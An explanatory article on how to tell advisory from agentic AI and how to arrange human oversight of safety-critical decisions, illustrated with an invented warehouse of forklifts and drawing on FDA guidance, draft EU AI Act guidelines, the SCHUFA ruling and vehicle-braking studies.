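# Human oversight of advisory and agentic AI in safety-critical decisions

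## What advisory AI, agentic AI and human oversight are

Advisory AI is artificial intelligence whose output has no effect until a person decides to act on it. Agentic AI chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without needing a person's decision on each one. Human oversight is the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, understand its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. All three matter most in safety-critical decisions, which can lead to injury or death if they are wrong, late or not made. Aviation, medicine and process plants have long used both machines that advise and machines that act. Warehouses, where forklifts and people on foot share a floor, are now getting both kinds of AI.

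### One near miss, three responses

In an invented example, a warehouse runs three 8-hour shifts with 40 forklifts, one supervisor on each shift and a single safety manager for the whole site. Software uses cameras above the aisles to assess all 20,000 daily encounters between forklifts and pedestrians. Twenty of these, or one in a thousand, are real near misses, which could have caused injury but did not. A separate AI system, the maintenance agent, handles the upkeep of the forklifts and other equipment. It proposes or takes 400 actions a shift, such as booking an inspection or ordering a part.

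A forklift in this warehouse reverses out of an aisle and passes half a metre behind a worker scanning a pallet label. The worker is unhurt. The cameras record the incident, and the company could have set up the software to respond in any of three ways.

It could send the safety manager a report with a video clip, the location and an estimate of the distance, which she would see the next morning. She may notice that this is the fourth such event at that aisle in a month and have the pallets moved, or she may decide that the clip shows nothing unusual and close the report. The aisle stays as it was until she acts. The report comes too late to help the worker with the scanner, but it could help protect workers who use the aisle later.

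The software could warn the driver by sounding a buzzer in the cab when it calculates that the truck and a worker are about to collide. The driver then brakes, steers away or carries on. This is still advisory AI, because the software does not control the truck. But the driver has perhaps a second or two to decide, while the safety manager has all morning, and it is a separate question whether such a hurried choice would legally count as a response to advice.

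The software could instead slow the forklift to walking pace itself, whether or not the driver has seen anybody. The driver would find out by feeling the truck slow down. This is a thin example of agentic AI, because the software takes one step and makes no plan. If it followed a fixed rule, such as a speed limit within three metres of any detected person, many engineers would call it automation. The maintenance agent is a fuller example. It may read a fault code, take a forklift out of service, order a brake part and then rearrange the week's inspections, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Neither system needs a person's approval before it acts, and this is the feature that matters most for oversight.

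Safety-critical decisions arise throughout these examples, including in the slowest part. If the safety manager never opens the report and the pallets stay where they are, the failure to decide can injure someone just as a wrong decision can. Most of the maintenance agent's 400 actions, such as reordering labels, are harmless, but postponing a brake inspection is safety-critical.

A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts within limits as a person monitors it and can step in. A shift supervisor in the loop who must approve all 400 of the maintenance agent's actions in eight hours has to approve one every 72 seconds, which leaves no time for the rest of the job. A supervisor on the loop can do other work, but may not be watching when the agent makes a rare bad choice.

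The overseer is the named person who has the task, competence and authority to oversee the system. The authority is easy to forget. Suppose the rota lists the night supervisor as responsible for the automatic slow-down, but only the safety manager may change its settings or turn it off. The night supervisor then lacks the authority to be the overseer, and because the safety manager cannot work all three shifts each day, the slow-down has no overseer for much of the time.

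### The four stages of automation

Each of the three responses automates a different share of the same job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages that much later research also uses: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, points out that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The driving-simulator study *Information, assessment, or decision* applies the same stages to an unaided driver, who takes in sights and sounds, assesses the situation, chooses a response and carries it out. So one can ask which of these stages a device in the cab takes over.

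For the invented warehouse, the answer looks like this.

| Response | Gathering information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the safety manager | Cameras | Software | Safety manager | Safety manager and floor staff |
| Warning to the driver | Cameras | Software | Driver, prompted by the buzzer | Driver |
| Automatic slow-down | Cameras | Software | Software | Truck's speed controller |

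The first two columns are the same in every row, so if a tall pallet hides the worker from the cameras, there will be no report, no buzzer and no slow-down. A person who makes the final decision cannot make up for this unless they have another way of knowing the worker is there, such as a driver's glance over the shoulder. Even the report, which looks like the mildest use of AI, depends on software to select a handful of 20,000 encounters for the safety manager to review, so the software largely determines what the decisions she makes are about.

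Within a stage, automation comes in degrees. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, applies a ten-point scale to the decision and action stages. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 4 the robot proposes something and the person stays free to choose otherwise. At level 6 the robot allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead, and at level 10 it decides and acts alone. Levels 4 and 6 look like neighbours, yet the line between advisory and agentic AI runs between them, because of what happens when the person does not answer. Suppose the maintenance agent sends the supervisor a message that forklift 12 will return to service in ten minutes unless she objects. If she is at the far end of the building dealing with a spill, forklift 12 returns to service. Under a level 4 arrangement it would have stayed parked. (The numbers themselves are a poor guide without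 their definitions: *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes a scale on which full manual control is level 0.)

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes the procedure. The designer picks a level of automation for one stage and considers how it would affect people's mental workload, vigilance, awareness of the situation and skills. If the harm would be great enough to make people perform badly when they have to take over, the designer adjusts the level and assesses it again. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. The procedure is then repeated for the next stage.

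A designer applying the procedure to the slow-down would first ask whether drivers would look behind them less once they expected the truck to slow by itself, and how they would manage when the cameras were down. A worried designer might use the buzzer instead, but that leaves the driver only a second or two to react, which would also lead to some collisions. The procedure puts the questions in a sensible order, but the designer still has the hard task of weighing lapses in vigilance against crashes.

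### Oversight and control

People often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the two words, found much confusion, and proposed a distinction. Control is the practical work of limiting, directing or stopping what a system does, before or during operation, in order to prevent failures. Oversight is a policy and management function, or takes place after the event, or both, and more often serves to detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to prevent the next one. Part of the idea comes from research on company boards, whose members monitor managers without doing the managers' work.

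Under this distinction, the driver's braking is control, and so is the automatic slow-down, whose limits an engineer set before the truck ever moved. The safety manager's review of last month's near misses is oversight, and Manheim and Homewood list near-miss reporting as an after-the-fact form of it. They add that any oversight meant to prevent harm must be backed by control. A safety manager who reads every report but cannot close an aisle or lower a speed limit may see which accidents are likely but cannot prevent them.

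The definition of human oversight given at the start is somewhat wider than Manheim and Homewood's, because it includes the power to override and stop, which they would count as control. Separating oversight from control is still useful because it keeps the overseer from having to drive the machines, and no one can personally steer 40 forklifts. Some systems also run too fast for anyone to step in. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, where designers have to set the limits in advance. The forklift slow-down is probably one of these systems. Its overseer works before the event, by approving the distance and speed at which it triggers, and afterward, by checking whether forklifts slowed when they should have. The time budget, which is how long a person has to respond to a hazard, strongly affects which decisions AI may carry out.

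Sometimes the classification depends on where management draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a person at the end who rejects faulty products. Management can treat this as a machine with a separate overseer, or as a single system with a human in the loop. They accept either, provided that the company states how it supervises the system, what the supervision is for and how it achieves that purpose. The same choice applies to the driver of a forklift that slows down automatically. If the company documents that the driver oversees the slow-down function, the cab needs an indicator that shows when the function has stopped working, because the driver cannot oversee it otherwise.

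Adding a person to the process does not achieve much by itself. Manheim and Homewood warn of systems in which the human approves, as a formality, a result that the computer has in effect already fixed. They also distinguish two reasons why a reviewer might miss a mistake. The reviewer may make an ordinary human error, which a second review can help with, or may lack the understanding needed to recognise that type of failure, in which case more review of the same sort will not help. For example, if nobody in the safety office knows that tall pallets block the cameras, a second person reading the reports will also fail to notice that near misses are missing from them.

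Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The safety manager would show this bias if she closed a report because the software scored the encounter as harmless, even though the clip showed the worker jumping clear.

### How far warehouses have gone

The fullest recent figures come from *The state of generative and agentic AI in warehouse operations*, a report by the Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, a warehouse technology company. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational Decisions by 2028* (17 November 2026) summarised the results. Nearly 2,000 experienced supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries answered the survey. The article does not give the survey dates or the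 response rate.

Fifty-six percent of organisations said they had agentic AI in large-scale deployment or full integration. About three in four AI applications had been at their current stage for less than a year. In 51% of the agentic uses (not of warehouses or inventory movements), the AI decides on inventory movements without human approval, and in 42% it corrects data without approval. Companies were much warier of letting AI make commitments to customers (22%) or financial decisions (12%) without approval. The most common form of oversight was the human on the loop.

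Companies seem to restrict AI where a mistake would lose them money or a customer, but consider it safe to let AI decide where stock goes. This should make a safety manager uncomfortable, because inventory decisions can also put people at risk. For example, an agent that moves the fastest-selling goods to the racks beside the canteen door also sends a stream of forklifts past that door.

The survey found that 57% of organisations expect AI to "make or execute" over a quarter of the day-to-day operating decisions in their warehouses on its own by 2028. Among companies that have already fully integrated the technology, the figure is 70%. The article's headline says AI is "likely" to do this, but the survey measured companies' expectations of new technology, which have no track record as forecasts. The phrase "make or execute" also combines two of the four stages, so it would cover both software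 that carries out a supervisor's decision and software that makes the decision itself.

The answers are also self-reported. A respondent who picks "human on the loop" is describing an arrangement, and a survey of this kind cannot establish whether anyone is watching the screen at a given time. Mecalux has a commercial interest in warehouses buying more automation, and it is closely linked to the research. MIT CTL's *MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics Launches Lab Supported by Mecalux* describes the laboratory as founded with the company's support. This does not make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to seek confirmation from an independent source.

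The larger limitation is that the survey covers operations, not injuries. Organisations with comprehensive, actively enforced AI governance were about twice as likely to report significant, documented improvements from agentic AI (46% against 23%). However, these were improvements in whatever measure each company was targeting, and the report describes the link as an association, not proof of cause. The result therefore does not support the claim that good AI governance reduces accidents, though that claim may be plausible. According to MHL News' *AI is Embedded in 60% of Warehouses* (2025), the previous year's edition of the survey listed safety monitoring among the everyday uses of AI in warehouses, along with order picking and equipment maintenance. The article does not specify how much of that monitoring leads to a report and how much leads to a truck slowing down.

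The consulting firm Capgemini found a much lower figure when it surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries about supply chains. MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports that 22% of their organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents. Only a quarter of the executives expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025, and 84% said that people must keep the authority to validate AI-generated decisions. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, which may explain some of the difference between 22% and 56%.

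Some of it may also come from the word "agent", which the industry uses loosely. MHL News reported a list of warehouse trends from the research firm Gartner that includes a category of "suggestive and semiautonomous agents", which recommend the steps of a task or partly execute them. By the definitions above, an agent that only recommends is advisory AI, and one that executes without waiting for approval is agentic AI. A company with either kind could truthfully say in a survey that it uses agents.

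## How to tell whether a system advises or acts

Whether a system advises or acts depends on where its outputs go and whether someone has to make a decision before they take effect. The product's name is not a reliable guide, because suppliers sell both kinds of AI as "agents". The system's settings are more informative than its brochure, because a customer can often make an advisory system act by switching on automatic approval.

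### The procedure

1. List the product's outputs and trace each one to its first effect in the world. A message on a screen is not yet an effect. A truck slowing down is one, and so is an order reaching a supplier.
2. Ask what happens if nobody responds. If the effect comes anyway, the function acts.
3. If the effect waits for a person, ask whether that person has the time, the independent information and the authority to refuse.
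4. Record a result for each function, and never a single result for the whole product.

Tracing an output's effects takes patience when one program feeds another. Suppose the invented warehouse's maintenance agent marks forklift 7 as unavailable in a database. If the software that assigns trucks to drivers reads the same database, the agent has acted, because forklift 7 gets no work that day and no person decided that it should stand idle. This is true even though the entry looks like a note for the supervisor.

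The second step identifies actions that look like questions, such as the notice that forklift 12 will return to service in ten minutes unless the supervisor objects. It shows who decides but not which default is safer. That depends on the task, since leaving a truck parked harms nobody but leaving pallets at a blind corner might.

In the third step, time means enough time to read the advice and check it. Independent information is anything the person can learn without relying on the same software, such as by looking down the aisle. Authority can be weaker than the rota suggests. For example, a supervisor who must justify every refusal in writing, but never an approval, will soon learn to approve. If the person lacks any of the three, the function still fits the definition of advisory AI, but the person's response adds little protection, so the company should oversee the function as though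 it acted.

The procedure works equally well for ordinary automation, such as a fixed speed limiter.

### Four cases

The table applies the procedure to the invented warehouse and to Project Eluna, an AI system for Amazon warehouse managers. The maintenance agent has two rows because the procedure gives different results for two of its functions.

| Function | First effect | If nobody responds | Power to refuse | Result |
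|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss report | Safety manager has the pallets moved | Pallets stay | Yes: she has a morning, a video clip and the right to move them | Advises |
| Automatic slow-down | Truck slows | Truck slows anyway | None beforehand | Acts |
| Maintenance agent orders a part | Supplier ships the part | Order goes out anyway | Only by cancelling later | Acts |
| Maintenance agent proposes postponing a brake inspection | Supervisor changes the date | Inspection keeps its date | Depends on her workload | Advises, perhaps in form only |
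| Project Eluna recommends an action | Manager carries it out | Nothing changes | Depends on the site | Advises |

The near-miss report is the clearest case of advice, but the safety manager can refuse only the reports that the software selects for her. If the software flagged exactly the 20 real near misses, 19,980 encounters would remain each day, and she would need more than 55 hours to watch them all at ten seconds a clip. If the software also deletes that footage every night, the deletion is a separate function that counts as acting, and it erases the footage of any near miss that the software wrongly scored as harmless.

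The slow-down is an action, though a supplier might call it advice because the driver can press a pedal to override it. The override is a valuable means of control, but the truck has already slowed by the time the driver uses it. The buzzer in the cab is harder to classify. It passes the second step as advice because it leaves the response to the driver, but a driver with only a second or two cannot check whether the warning is right, so the buzzer is advisory in form only.

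The maintenance agent shows why a single label for a product misleads. A manager who hears that "the agent only makes proposals" may think of the inspections and forget the orders. It is doubtful that even the proposals count as advice if the supervisor has only 72 seconds for each. That might be enough time to open the truck's brake record, but not to walk over and look at the truck.

Amazon's Project Eluna is advisory by the definitions used here, although Amazon calls it agentic. It recommends actions to managers, and a recommendation has no effect unless a manager acts on it. Amazon's label may refer to how the software arrives at a recommendation, for instance by choosing which data to look up next, but that has little bearing on who decides. If Amazon later let Eluna reassign staff without waiting for a manager, that one function would become agentic, even though the product's name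 stayed the same. It could also become safety-critical, since moving ten people to the loading bay puts ten more pedestrians near the forklifts.

### Medical advice that a doctor can check

American law on medical software already contains a detailed version of the third step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some of the software that advises doctors from the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on how it reads that exclusion. The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Software has to meet four criteria to stay outside the definition of a device:

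1. Its makers do not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives that person recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

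The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. A single blood glucose result, for example, is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses the stream is a device. Under the third criterion, software may give a doctor a ranked list of treatments, but it may not replace or direct the doctor's judgement. Software that advises patients instead of professionals also fails this criterion. However, where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

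The fourth criterion bears most on oversight. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the data it needs, and, in plain language, how its makers developed and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output alert the doctor to missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. These details give the doctor grounds for disagreeing. If the software recommends a drug without giving reasons, the doctor can still refuse but has nothing to base the refusal on.

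None of this helps a doctor who has no time to read it. The FDA therefore holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion. The FDA links this to automation bias, which in its view increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. (Why people accept wrong advice even when they do have time is a separate subject, covered later.)

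Two examples in the guidance differ almost only in time frame. In the first, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Because it gives a single answer, it falls under the FDA's concession, and the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. In the second, software with the same functions predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, and the FDA treats it as a device and oversees it. A doctor who learns that a patient has a raised long-term risk can look up the study behind the estimate, repeat the blood pressure reading and discuss it at the next appointment. If the patient may have a heart attack tonight, the doctor will probably act before making those checks.

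In other examples from the guidance, the concession covers software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not software that recommends one for acute back pain after an injury. It also covers estimates of the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not a prediction during surgery that is meant to trigger an immediate response.

The 24-hour figure is not a fixed limit. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing held on 11 March, includes a question about this example. An official answered that the software fails the fourth criterion because the doctor lacks time to consider the basis of the recommendation, but that other software predicting harm within 24 hours would not necessarily fail. Use in acute care does not by itself make software a device either, and some alerts may remain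 outside the definition if the doctor has time to consider the reasons for them. The officials also explained that the agency had dropped time pressure from its reading of the third criterion and now considers it only under the fourth. The FDA therefore still treats urgent advice as advice, but objects when nobody can check it in time.

This leaves developers without a number to design to, but a fixed number would probably work badly. A pharmacist may need two minutes to check a warning about a drug interaction, whereas checking a proposed cancer treatment could take days. The relevant measure is the time the person has compared with the time a proper check takes.

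Software that fails a criterion remains a device, so someone other than the treating doctor has to consider its safety and effectiveness. The FDA does not ban it, and failing the criterion does not make it agentic, since a doctor still makes the decision.

The guidance does not apply to warehouses and is not binding even in medicine, and parts of it would fit warehouses poorly. The near-miss software analyses video, so applying the first criterion literally would exclude even the safety manager's non-urgent morning report. The reasoning behind the fourth criterion is easier to apply. The safety manager can review the basis of a report by watching the clip and visiting the aisle, but the driver has no time to review the basis of the buzzer before the truck reaches the worker. By that reasoning, a company should not treat the driver's reaction as an independent check on the software. It has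 to establish beforehand that the buzzer sounds when it should.

### The European draft guidelines

The EU's AI Act divides systems differently, imposing extra duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems the Commission considers high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

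They are also unfinished. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Its help page for the Act, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), still described the text as a draft in early September. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

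An AI system can qualify as high-risk by two routes. The first covers AI that is a product under EU product-safety law, such as a machine, or a safety component of one. The second covers uses listed in Annex III to the Act, including recruitment and the administration of justice. According to the European Commission, the rules for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028, after amendments postponed both dates. Forklift software would normally come under the product route.

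#### Safety components

Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Engineers usually keep the term "safety function" for something like an emergency stop, which they design and rate to bring about or keep a safe state. The European Commission applies the term more broadly, to any function that a system's provider intends to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. This includes detecting dangerous situations, detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone, supervising another safety system, and triggering a safe stop.

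An AI that only warns can therefore be a safety component, just as one that brakes can. The forklift slow-down closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a stop or slowdown. The buzzer detects the same danger and has the same purpose. The part of the maintenance agent that looks for worn brakes also seems to have a safety function, while the part that reorders labels does not.

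A provider also cannot avoid the definition of a safety component by describing the system's purpose as efficiency. The Commission gives the example of an AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. An AI that only schedules the heating to suit a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failures lead to a cold house or a higher bill. A warehouse operator could apply the same test to any software bought to save time by asking what the worst result of a malfunction would be.

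The near-miss report is harder to classify. It detects dangerous situations, but a safety component has to be part of a regulated product or intended to be. Ceiling cameras that serve only the safety manager's reports may not be part of any forklift, but they look much more like part of one once they control its speed.

A safety component is high-risk only if EU law also requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product, in which an outside body checks before sale that it meets the legal requirements. The European Commission treats this condition as met even if the manufacturer can avoid outside assessment by applying official harmonised standards, so a manufacturer cannot lower the AI's classification by choosing self-assessment. Whether the invented warehouse's slow-down is high-risk would depend on how the EU's Machinery Regulation treats that equipment, not just on whether it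 brakes by itself.

#### Human involvement and agents

Under the draft, a system with a use listed in Annex III does not escape high-risk status just because a person approves each output. That approval does not change what the system is for. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

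The way people take part may still help to show that a listed system qualifies for the Act's exemption, as Data Protection Report explains. The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment or improve work that a person has already finished. But whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its task. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having an overseer cannot exempt a system from that classification.

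The Commission's draft guidelines also address providers who split a system into harmless-looking pieces. According to Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, the draft treats AI systems that form part of a more complex one as a single system. This includes agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if the actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields notes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable, do only procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

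The fourth step of the procedure classifies functions one at a time to show where a person decides. The functions also have to be considered together to show what the chain as a whole decides. A warehouse needs both analyses, although this part of the draft covers the Annex III uses rather than forklifts. Suppose one module of the maintenance agent scores brake wear, a second ranks the week's jobs by score, and a third drops the lowest-ranked jobs when the workshop is full. The first two produce only numbers, but together the three can postpone a brake inspection without anybody choosing to. A reviewer can detect this by tracing each output to its first effect, even when that effect occurs in another module.

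### A credit score that counted as a decision

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the opposite arrangement, in which one organisation produces a score and another makes the decision, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies the scores to banks. The court had to decide whether such a score was itself an automated decision.

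The question arose under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which restricts decisions made about people solely by automated means. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the article applies when there is a decision about an individual, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or significantly affects the person. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and a refusal of credit was clearly the type of decision the article covers. It was unclear whether a score counted as a decision, because a bank still had to approve or refuse the credit.

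The Court held that it could. The law firm Michalsons reports that, under the ruling, establishing the score is automated decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The Court relied on the German court's description of banks' practice. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, an insufficient score led to the refusal of a loan "in almost all cases". The Court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring would be considered only preparatory, even though it had largely determined the result.

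The ruling concerns people's rights over their data, not their physical safety. Most near-miss reports would not raise the same question, because they lead to changes such as moving pallets rather than to decisions about a person. But if the camera software gave each driver a risk score, and the warehouse almost automatically took drivers with poor scores off the forklifts, a court might treat the score as the decision even if the supervisor had signed the form.

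The FDA and the Court also looked at different evidence. The FDA considers what a product enables a doctor to do, which a developer can address before selling it. The Court considered what banks did with the scores, which nobody can learn from the software alone. A company that classifies a warehouse system from its manual has checked only what the system enables workers to do, not how they use it.

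### If people always follow the advice

The SCHUFA case suggests an objection to the whole procedure. If a supervisor accepts every proposal from the maintenance agent, the agent decides what happens to the trucks, and the supervisor only passes its decisions on. Calling the agent advisory would then falsely reassure managers that somebody was checking. On this view, the second step checks only a formality, and a company should instead look at how often people follow the advice.

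The rate at which people follow advice is useful to know, but it is a poor test by itself, because people should follow good advice most of the time. Suppose 4 of the maintenance agent's 400 proposals in a shift are wrong. A supervisor who catches all four and accepts the rest follows the advice 99% of the time. A supervisor who approves everything without looking catches none of the errors but has almost the same rate, 100%.

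A third supervisor refuses four proposals picked at random, perhaps to look attentive. She also follows the advice 99% of the time, but on average she catches only 0.04 errors a shift, or one every 25 shifts. Occasional refusals therefore do not show that a supervisor is checking. The company has to find out whether the refused proposals were wrong, which requires some other way of identifying errors.

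A real power to refuse also matters when the system breaks down. Suppose a faulty software update makes the maintenance agent treat worn brakes as new. If the agent acts on its own, it may have postponed twenty inspections before the night supervisor finishes dealing with a spill. If it can only propose changes, the inspections keep their dates until she returns, and twenty proposals to postpone at once would look odd to anyone who knows the trucks. This difference remains even if she has agreed with the agent every day for a year, but it offers little protection if she returns to a long queue and presses "approve all".

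The objection does not show that advice and action are the same, but it does mean that a company that wants credit for human judgement needs evidence of it, such as cases where the overseer was right to reject the advice, or tests in which the overseer caught a planted error. Without such evidence, the company should assume that people who always follow the advice will follow it even when it is wrong, and set the same limits on the system as on one that acts by itself.

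## Choosing which safety decisions AI may carry out

A company can choose which safety decisions to hand to AI by asking four questions about each one, in this order:

1. How long is the time budget, the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which a response can prevent harm?
2. Can somebody undo a wrong action before it hurts anyone?
3. Which does more harm, a missed action or a wrong one?
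4. Can a person check the output, and would the check improve the decision?

The first thing to consider is how much time is available, because too little time can rule out human approval by itself. If a decision must be made within two seconds, a supervisor cannot approve it, however well she knows the trucks.

The answers lead to one of four arrangements. With advice, the AI makes a recommendation, and a person decides and acts. With approval, the AI prepares an action and waits for a person to agree. With bounded action, the AI acts on its own within limits people set beforehand. The fourth arrangement is a conventional safety function that works without AI, such as an emergency stop.

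### The time budget of a forklift

In the invented warehouse, suppose a forklift is travelling at 3 metres per second (m/s), about 7 miles an hour, towards a worker 9 m away whom the driver has not seen. If the forklift brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 3² ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.25 m to stop, so it must start braking at least 2.25 m from the worker. It covers the 6.75 m before that point in 2.25 s, which is the time budget.

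A driver who takes 1.5 s to react to a buzzer uses 4.5 m of the distance. That leaves 0.75 s for the cameras to detect the worker and the buzzer to sound. If the warning takes 1 s, the truck travels 3 m before the buzzer sounds and 4.5 m while the driver reacts, and it needs another 2.25 m to stop. The total is 9.75 m, so the truck hits the worker at about 1.7 m/s. If an automatic slow-down starts braking after 0.3 s and brakes to a halt, the truck stops in 0.9 + 2.25 = 3.15 m.

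A warning after 0.3 s would also have worked if the driver reacted quickly, since the truck would have stopped in 7.65 m. A driver who took 2 s to react would need 9.15 m and would hit the worker. At shorter distances, even an alert driver could not stop in time.

| Distance at first detection | Time budget | Driver reacts to a buzzer in 1.5 s | Automatic braking after 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | 2.25 s | Stops if the buzzer sounds within 0.75 s | Stops 5.85 m short |
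| 6 m | 1.25 s | Collision, however fast the buzzer | Stops 2.85 m short |
| 3 m | 0.25 s | Collision at full speed | Collision at about 0.8 m/s |

Between 3.15 m and 6.75 m, only automatic braking can prevent this collision. Below 3.15 m, even automatic braking is too late, so the company has to slow the trucks down or keep people out of their way. Halving the speed to 1.5 m/s cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and the automatic system then stops the truck in about 1 m. A lower speed limit at a blind corner may therefore prevent more collisions than a better buzzer.

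All these values are assumptions, and a real site would have to measure its own. For example, a load that might slide off the forks could limit braking to 1 m/s². The truck would then need 4.5 m to brake, and at 9 m the driver's reaction would use up the whole time budget.

A supervisor who receives an alert a minute later can only prevent the next event, perhaps by closing the aisle. She has until another truck and another worker meet there to decide, which may be days. Advice can therefore be enough for deciding whether to close the aisle, even though it comes too late to stop the truck.

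### Warnings and automatic braking on the road

Road vehicles allow a comparison that warehouses don't, because carmakers have sold some cars with only a forward collision warning and others with automatic emergency braking as well. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues used data from a partnership between eight carmakers and the US Department of Transportation to match records of 47 million vehicles to police crash reports from 13 states.

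The researchers had no reliable mileage figures for each car, so they compared how often cars ran into the vehicle in front with how often other vehicles ran into them from behind. A car's own forward sensors should have little effect on the second number, so it roughly measures exposure to traffic. They also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

Cars with only a warning had 16% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking, and cars with both had 49% fewer. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 19% and 53%. Cars with both therefore had about 39% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with only a warning (51 rather than 84 for every 100 among cars with neither).

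Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, separated the effects of the two features more clearly, because some of the cars she studied braked without warning the driver first. Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared crash rates per insured vehicle in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. Warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, and both features together by 50%. Braking without a warning reduced them by 43%, even though it worked only at speeds up to 19 miles an hour. A later IIHS study of General Motors vehicles with both features also found a 43% reduction, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Latest Study Confirms Value of Automatic Braking Systems* (2018).

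Cicchino also found that other vehicles ran into the back of cars with both features 20% more often. Sudden braking is one plausible cause, although cars with only low-speed braking were struck less often than cars without it. In a warehouse, a forklift that brakes suddenly could be hit from behind by another forklift.

Professional drivers may benefit more from warnings than the average motorist does. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) compared heavy road trucks from 62 carriers over more than two billion miles. Warnings reduced rear-end crashes by 44%, and automatic braking reduced them by 41%, so braking had no advantage. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested that it might reflect who drives trucks and how, or differences between the carriers' systems. Forklift drivers are also trained and work under supervision, so a buzzer could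 help them more too. However, training cannot help when the time available is shorter than any driver's reaction time.

#### Pedestrians, low speeds and reflective vests

A forklift that threatens a person on foot differs from a car that threatens another car. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), the newest report from PARTS, covers 98 million vehicles and again shows about half as many rear-end crashes with automatic braking (49.1% fewer). But cars with pedestrian braking had only 8.5% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). PARTS no longer analyses cars that only warn, because few newer models lack automatic braking, so the report cannot update the comparison between warning the driver and braking automatically in rear-end crashes.

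Speed matters too. Aukema and colleagues found that warning plus braking prevented only 24% of rear-end crashes on roads with limits under 25 miles an hour. They suggest some cars were travelling too slowly for the brakes to activate, and that police reports omit many minor crashes. A forklift at 7 miles an hour is slower still, but its manufacturer can design the system for that speed.

Automatic braking also depends on recognising what is in front of the vehicle. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, but those with motorcycles by 41% and those with medium or heavy trucks by 38%. A warehouse system likewise has to recognise people who are crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden by a pallet.

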